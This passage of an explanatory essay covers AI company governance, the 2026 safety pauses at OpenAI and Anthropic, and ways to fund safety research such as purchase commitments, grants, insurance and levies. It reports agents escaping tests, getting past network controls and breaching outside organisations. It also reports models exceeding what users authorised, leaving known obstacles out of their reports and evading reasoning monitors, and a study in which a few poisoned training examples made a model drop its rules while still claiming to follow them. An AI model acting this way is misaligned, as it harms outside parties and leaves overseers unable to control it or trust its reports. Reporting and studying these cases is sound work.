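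Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes how Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board, which makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The exemption allows Daniela Amodei, a founder, the company's president and Dario's sister, to sit on the committee. The trustees can fill only three of the board's seven seats without the committee's agreement.

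Anthropic can also dissolve the trust. When Fried and Reiter wrote, a supermajority of investors could do this, and Fried thought this power made the arrangement workable because trustees who fear removal won't go too far. But AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, had earlier looked at similar terms and doubted that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Since the listing, dissolving the trust has required the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders.

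Outside investors therefore can't remove the trust against the founders' wishes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School worries that founders and employees might ally against the trustees, for example in a dispute over delaying a powerful model for more tests. Both groups have a lot of money at stake. Each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion at the listing, and the 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. A delay that cut the share price by 10 per cent would cost the average employee $4.4 million on paper.

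Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of safety, and people with $40 million may care less about another $4 million than about staying alive. But OpenAI's staff also included many people who cared about safety, and nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive in 2023.

Amodei answered such doubts on the day of the listing by promising that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models are safe and under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He also argued that the new money makes it easier to do the right thing, and a rich company can indeed withstand a delay better than a poor one. But the February policy makes an exception for a close race that his promise doesn't, and he didn't say which would apply.

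### What stopped work in 2026

Both companies held back some work in 2026 after a series of accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September, another agent got past network controls during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press connected this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which a spokesperson said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*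 (2026).

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it had only recently resumed training, after cutting the models off from the internet.

Accidents best explain the timing, since each pause followed one within weeks, but they don't explain why OpenAI stopped instead of fixing the fault and carrying on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may have influenced that decision. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level in hacking. But under these rules an internal group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject.

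Regulation probably had some influence too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's law on advanced AI and a European code of practice, so OpenAI could face legal trouble if it ignored its own safety rules. OpenAI says some of these practices go beyond what the law requires.

Ordinary commercial motives are enough to explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for two months. OpenAI said the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised or report clearly on what it had done. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files would consider both to be defects, so delaying such a product may cost less than releasing it.

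OpenAI's later behaviour also makes it hard to tell how strict its standard was. Its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model was more likely than the original GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1, which the report doesn't compare it with, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards around it. But OpenAI released a model that was worse than the original GPT-6 Astra on a problem very similar to one of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1.

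Anthropic's restraint that summer also followed accidents. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it announced that it had stopped external hacking tests and had paused, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. It kept training in other ways, so its pause was narrower than OpenAI's in September.

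According to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic also says it gave up image and video generation, which it calls "commercially attractive", to save computing power for research and safety. A company could make the same choice simply to concentrate on its best-selling products. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the saved computing power went to safety.

A pause would be clearer evidence of conviction if the company stopped profitable work before any accident, while a close rival continued. Neither company paused under those conditions. Their leaders may still have been sincere, since someone who sincerely fears AI would also stop after an accident.

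### Whether one company can slow down alone

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, for companies and countries to coordinate, and for independent evaluators to work inside each laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Altman agreed that developers should pace their work, and later called the competition between them a "race dynamic in the fog of war".

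Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. The release doesn't contradict the essay, which proposed a collective slowdown, but it shows how little the proposal required of Anthropic in the meantime. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will admit the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, the practice that worries Coxon most.

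On the day of the listing, Amodei compared Anthropic to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, could now go 200, and has chosen to go 90. Even by that comparison, the company is moving 50% faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had been, mostly because its researchers use AI.

OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strongest form of some analysts' claim that no leading company would slow down alone, because its rivals would take its customers. OpenAI stopped training its best models for up to seven weeks, and investors were still discussing a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November. But it kept selling its existing models throughout and had a new one ready before Anthropic's listing. A year-long pause would be a much harder test.

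There is also no sign that Anthropic slowed down in response. This is what Gan's model predicts for a small slowdown, but Anthropic might have acted differently if OpenAI had offered to stay paused for as long as Anthropic did.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its new safety requirements slow its releases. OpenAI published it the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out and the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. If the claim is right, the time between OpenAI's major model releases should grow, which outsiders can check.

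On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a safety role for company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and he promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. The auditors could still help by letting each company verify that the others are being careful, since Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms can hold back together when they can see one another's behaviour. The auditors would then have to share some findings with rivals or the public, and companies have little reason to agree to this voluntarily.

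### What outsiders can learn from these cases

Protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has tried to get companies to compete on safety. Both descriptions could be accurate. The founders can sincerely want safer AI, own shares worth $20 billion each, and believe that owning the shares helps them make AI safer. People in that position may not know which motive led to a particular decision.

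The companies also supply most of the facts. Outsiders know about the pauses because OpenAI and Anthropic announced them, and they can't count the pauses that managers considered and rejected. The prospectus is more reliable than a blog post because a company can be sued for misleading investors, but securities law focuses on information that matters to investors. METR's estimate was valuable because it came from outside the company and didn't make the company look good.

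Nobody can observe what either company would have done without investors. If OpenAI had remained a nonprofit with $130 million, it might never have built a model dangerous enough to need a pause, but another company might have built one instead. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, both left to found AI companies, and Gioino reports that neither founder gave independent guardians power over investors. If enough companies with and without such guardians survive, researchers may learn more by comparing how long each kind delays a model after the company's own tests find a fault.

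## Attempts to change the incentives, and their results

Governments and donors can try to change what research pays by buying results that lack a commercial market, giving researchers money directly, or charging companies for the danger they create. They have the most experience with buying results, mainly vaccines and medicines.

### A promise to buy vaccines

Pull funding, such as a prize or a purchase guarantee, is money promised for a result. The best-known test of it began in 2009, when Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year.

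Each company that joined the scheme promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. The donors added $3.50 to the price of the early doses, so the company received $7 a dose until it had used up its share of the fund. That share depended on how much of the annual target of 200 million doses the company promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year, 15 per cent of the target, which entitled each to $225 million. This was enough to top up about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million each would deliver over the decade. The donors intended the early payments to cover the cost of building factories, and the price cap to keep the vaccine affordable afterwards.

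The economist Michael Kremer, who had helped develop the idea, reviewed the results with two colleagues in 2020. They counted three vaccines and more than 150 million immunised children, and cited an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. The third vaccine came from the Serum Institute of India, at about $2 a dose.

People disagree about how many of the vaccines' benefits the purchase commitment caused. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and GSK and Pfizer had almost finished developing their new ones when the scheme began. Médecins Sans Frontières complained that donors were subsidising two companies that already earned billions from these vaccines in rich countries. The Serum Institute's vaccine was at a much earlier stage of development, but the Gates Foundation also paid for development support.

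Kremer and his colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with a rotavirus vaccine that had no purchase commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner. This is reasonable evidence that the money sped up supply, though the two vaccines differed in other ways. It is little evidence that the money produced new science, and Finkelstein didn't detect that effect in her study of American vaccine policy either.

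The scheme paid by the dose, which works for a disease that kills children every year, but no doses are used against a pandemic that hasn't happened. A government can still buy a stockpile, as the United States has done. Under Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion programme from 2004, it contracted for a smallpox drug that regulators approved in 2018, decades after the last natural case. It also cancelled an $878 million contract for an anthrax vaccine when the supplier missed a deadline. Pull funding can therefore work for a disaster that must never happen, if the buyer can specify the product and test it beforehand.

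### Antibiotics that doctors hold in reserve

The American company Achaogen spent about 15 years developing plazomicin, an antibiotic for resistant urinary infections. The US government contributed more than $100 million. Regulators approved the drug in June 2018, and Achaogen sold less than $1 million worth that year. The company filed for bankruptcy in April 2019 and sold its assets for about $16 million.

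Achaogen had also failed to get plazomicin approved for bloodstream infections, and that approval would have made the drug more valuable to hospitals. But even a better drug would have faced the same market, in which doctors hold new antibiotics back, patients take them for only a week or two, and older drugs are cheap. The company must still pay for manufacturing, safety monitoring and further trials.

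Achaogen had plenty of push funding, which is money paid in advance for research. What it lacked was income after approval. The main remedies deal with different parts of this problem:

| | CARB-X grants | British subscription | Proposed PASTEUR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments and foundations | The National Health Service | The US government |
| What earns the money | Early research | Having a useful antibiotic available | Having a useful antibiotic available |
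| Size | Part of each project's costs | £5–20 million per drug per year | $750 million to $3 billion per drug, over up to ten years |
| History | Running since 2016 | Began in England in 2022, UK-wide rules from 2024 | Bills of 2020, 2021 and 2023 didn't become law |

CARB-X takes on much of the risk that early research will fail, but a company that succeeds may still go bankrupt, as Achaogen did. The subscription solves that problem by paying the company the same amount however much or little its drug is used, so the company has no reason to encourage doctors to overuse it. England began with two drugs, from Pfizer and the Japanese company Shionogi, at up to £10 million a year each. The trial has shown that a health service can run such a scheme but, because both drugs already existed, not that companies will invent new antibiotics in response.

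Britain's payments are also too small to do that alone. In the earlier drug-development example, companies did no research unless they expected a profit of more than $50 million a year. The highest British payment is about half that. An American contract would be worth $75–300 million a year and could pass the threshold on its own. The 2023 bill provided $6 billion, enough for two to eight drugs.

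Subscriptions suit rare disasters better than payment by the dose, because the seller earns money even in years without a disaster. They still require a product that experts can assess and a government that won't cancel the payments after several such years.

### Grants for AI alignment

No government can yet write a purchase contract for a safe superhuman AI, because nobody knows how to test for one, but grants are easier to arrange. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the British government launched the Alignment Project with £15 million in July 2025 to support alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend.

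By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, for 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The total averages about £450,000 per project and equals roughly 6 per cent of what donors gave to AI safety in 2025. The money comes from governments, companies and donors. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also partners.

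The UK government had its own reasons for joining. Its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presents alignment as a way to build trust in technologies that improve public services and create jobs. That motive favours research that reassures people about present systems, though it needn't exclude other research.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 grant applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Fewer than one in 13 applicants received a grant. The timetable in the institute's *How to apply* allowed only a week between the deadline and the first-stage results, which is little time to judge hundreds of unfamiliar ideas.

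Some of the chosen projects are in areas that Delaney and colleagues thought companies would neglect. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system that should be safe by design. One of four Canadian projects uses game theory to study AI systems that work together, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI says its money does not influence how the Project selects research. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, sits on the advisory board. There is no sign that he or the company influenced any grant, but applicants who hope for more money or computing power may still avoid subjects that would embarrass a partner.

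An encouraging early result on this point comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a study the Project helped to fund. It tested a method for giving a model good motives, in which developers first train the model on many documents that describe how it should behave, then on a smaller set of worked examples. The researchers invented a trading company whose dispatcher had to follow a charter of rules, and trained a model on 190 million tokens (fragments of words) of such documents. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice.

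When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training after changing 164 of the examples (2 per cent) to favour profit. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, but it still endorsed the charter in conversation, so testing it only by talking to it would have missed the change.

This is bad news for any developer that relies on the method, and several of the Project's funders are developers. The study used an artificial task, and Baines and colleagues warn that companies may use the method differently in private. One unfavourable finding can't show that the whole portfolio is independent, but a funder hoping only for good publicity wouldn't want this result.

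The funding has been less steady than the research needs. In February the UK AI Security Institute said applications for another round would open in the summer, but by August the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants would follow. The Canadian projects received $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. The AI companies' own joint effort, the AI Safety Fund, is smaller. They set it up with philanthropists in 2023, and it has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

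### Whether public money would distort a young field

Some alignment researchers would rather have no public funding than a lot of it. They argue that politicians can't judge the research and will either spend the money for political reasons or defer to whoever looks like an expert. Large sums would attract people whose projects sound relevant but do nothing to solve the problem, and these people would soon outnumber the rest, review each other's proposals and train the newcomers. Medicine can survive much poor research because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no such test for the most dangerous systems. Some of the money would also fund work that makes AI more capable.

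Others reply that the amount of money and the difficulty of the subject cause these problems, regardless of who pays. Private funders of AI safety also rely on superficial signs of quality, since few have time to check the technical details. Governments already support specialised research that politicians don't understand. France pays for many secure academic posts and does exceptionally well in pure mathematics. Machine learning still made progress as it grew into a huge field with a lot of public support.

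The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians can check a proof and machine learning researchers have benchmarks, but an alignment paper can contain a correct proof about a system unlike any that companies will build. The critics are therefore right that quality will be hard to maintain, though their argument applies most strongly to sudden, very large sums. The Alignment Project rejected more than nine in ten applicants, so it could probably have spent somewhat more without running out of reasonable proposals. It also funds experiments that others can repeat, such as the one by Baines and colleagues.

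Publicly funded researchers may also lack access to the best models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered an international safety laboratory similar to CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. The group, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, worried that companies wouldn't give the laboratory enough access to their models, and that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they could do more good. Grants to universities draw fewer people away from the companies but don't solve the problem of access.

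Grants suit research on preventing a disaster that must never happen, because researchers get the money before any harm occurs. But grants don't penalise a company that ignores the results.

### Making the risk-taker pay

Liability law is supposed to penalize companies for the harm they cause. It works poorly when the harm is larger than a company's wealth, because the company can't pay more than it has. This is called the judgment-proof problem. A government can require companies to carry insurance, which makes more money available for victims and gives the insurer a reason to demand safer behaviour.

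Nuclear power is the main precedent. American companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy private insurance, at first up to $60 million per plant. The government covered the next $500 million for a fee, and the Act capped liability at the total. Trout points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so a careless operator paid no more than a careful one with a plant of the same size.

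Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor operators. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Victims have no right to more from the industry, although Congress could vote to give them more help.

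The pool gives each operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and their mutual insurer takes the institute's ratings into account. The accident had frightened the whole industry, so the pool may not have been the reason they set up the institute. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims for Three Mile Island, and no accident since has been large enough to draw on the pool.

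The Price-Anderson Act gives nuclear operators a reason to supervise one another, but its cap on liability leaves part of the risk with the public. Congress designed the act for accidents after which courts, insurers and other operators would still be functioning.

### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can also make companies more careless, since someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this carelessness. To prevent losses, an insurer can inspect a company, charge more for risky behaviour, refuse cover, or pay for safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the article.

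He expects the largest gains from insuring catastrophes that strike outsiders, because customers already punish companies for faulty products. He also argues that AI companies underinvest in safety research because it is expensive to start and helps competitors who didn't pay for it. An insurer that covers all the companies can recover the cost of the research.

Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss, and research costing $150 million would halve that chance for all of them for a year. The research would reduce each developer's expected losses by $50 million, so none would pay for it alone. A single insurer covering all five would save an expected $250 million, which is more than the research costs. If each developer had a different insurer, no insurer would pay for it alone either.

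This is why Trout favours one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. He doesn't expect one to form without a law that requires cover against catastrophes. He would also bar a company from meeting the requirement by insuring through its own subsidiary, since the risk would stay within the company.

Insurers have often failed at this job. Insurers competing for customers have charged too little. Some have failed to agree on common standards, accepted box-ticking instead of real precautions, or encouraged clients to hide information that could be used in court. Trout also lists how new a risk is and how fast it changes among the factors that affect an insurer's success. Advanced AI looks difficult on both counts.

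Commercial insurers could also cover only a limited amount, which Trout estimates at about $20 billion per company. At $10 million per life, that would pay for 2,000 deaths. In 2025 he thought a $20 billion bill could bankrupt many AI start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised about $105 billion by selling shares, so it could probably pay. He doubts that holding an extra $20 billion would change how the heads of OpenAI or xAI behave, and thinks the race for customers and overconfidence matter at least as much.

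Nobody can insure against extinction. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes will also prevent the largest ones. That is plausible for a stolen model or a laboratory leak, where the same locks and checks help prevent both small and large catastrophes. It is less convincing for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control, because there may be no smaller accident to learn from.

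The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a modest harm that could easily have been too large to insure. If an accident did $1 billion of damage but had a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion, the company would owe an extra $10 billion. In his 2024 paper, Trout objects that courts would be guessing at these chances, and that companies might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening before a catastrophe.

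### Charging first and sharing the research bill

In 2024, Trout proposed that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. The fee would rise with the computing power used and with experts' estimates of the risk. To encourage honest estimates, the government would pay experts more when their answer is more common than the group had predicted.

A fee charged in advance suits an unrecoverable disaster better than damages charged afterwards. But the payment rule rewards experts for honest answers, which can still be wrong and can depend heavily on the wording of the question, as in the surveys of AI researchers described earlier. If the fee depended mostly on computing power, it would have the same flaw as the early nuclear fees, and developers would save little by being careful.

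The fees would help to pay for safety research through quadratic financing, a matching rule that gives more public money to projects with many contributors. A project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where each *c* is one developer's contribution. The government pays the difference between this total and what the developers gave. With contributions in millions of dollars:

| Contributions | Project receives | Government adds |
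|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $4 million | $4 million | Nothing |
| Two developers give $4 million and $1 million | $9 million | $4 million |
| Four developers give $1 million each | $16 million | $12 million |

The rule counters the temptation to let others pay. Suppose that each dollar of research is worth 30 cents to each of four developers. A dollar spent gains them $1.20 together, but none would spend it alone to gain 30 cents. Under the rule, when all four contribute equally, an extra dollar from one of them raises the project's total by about $4. That increase is worth about $1.20 to that developer, which is more than the dollar it spent.

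The rule is easy to cheat. A developer that passed its $4 million through four supposedly independent companies would get $16 million for its project instead of $4 million. Trout accepts that the scheme would need defences against fraud and collusion. The scheme also measures only what research is worth to developers. Unless the fees make developers bear the public's risk, they will choose projects that improve their products.

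### Levies and minimum shares for safety

A levy on AI chips would be simpler to collect, because the few companies that make advanced chips could easily report their sales. Chip buyers would pay it. If chip sales were $300 billion a year, a 1 per cent levy would raise $3 billion, more than five times what donors gave to AI safety in 2025. But a levy charges careful and careless developers the same amount, and in Jensen and colleagues' model it can raise the risk.

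In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued in *Science* that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Such a minimum would leave the companies' money inside the companies. No government has made one compulsory.

Companies could meet the target without doing any more safety research. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on research, of which 6 per cent, or $600 million, goes to safety. To reach the target of a third, it could relabel $2.7 billion of preference training, which also improves its products, as safety research. Or it could move $8.2 billion of research into its product development budget, leaving a research budget of $1.8 billion, of which the original $600 million is a third.

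Auditors could catch the crudest tricks, especially if a central fund paid them, as in the Gujarat experiment. But they would have to decide what preference training is for, and the researchers who do it may not agree on that.

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) models an intermediary that helps AI developers share data and computing power, charges them for the danger that the faster progress creates, and spends the fees on alignment research. The parameter ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the funded research is tied to general capability. Only a fraction 1 − ρ of the money speeds up safety research. If the fees raise $1 billion a year and ρ is 0.4, $600 million goes towards safety and $400 million speeds up AI. When ρ is too high, arranging more deals can't make the scheme work.

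Regulators could use a similar measure to decide what counts towards a minimum share. If models' scores on a safety test rise almost automatically as they become more capable, companies would get no credit for improving those scores. That would exclude much product work relabelled as safety research, but also some useful safety research, and regulators couldn't use it to assess theoretical work that has no test. Once money depended on the measure, companies would have a reason to invent safety tests that look unrelated to capability and have little to do with catastrophe.
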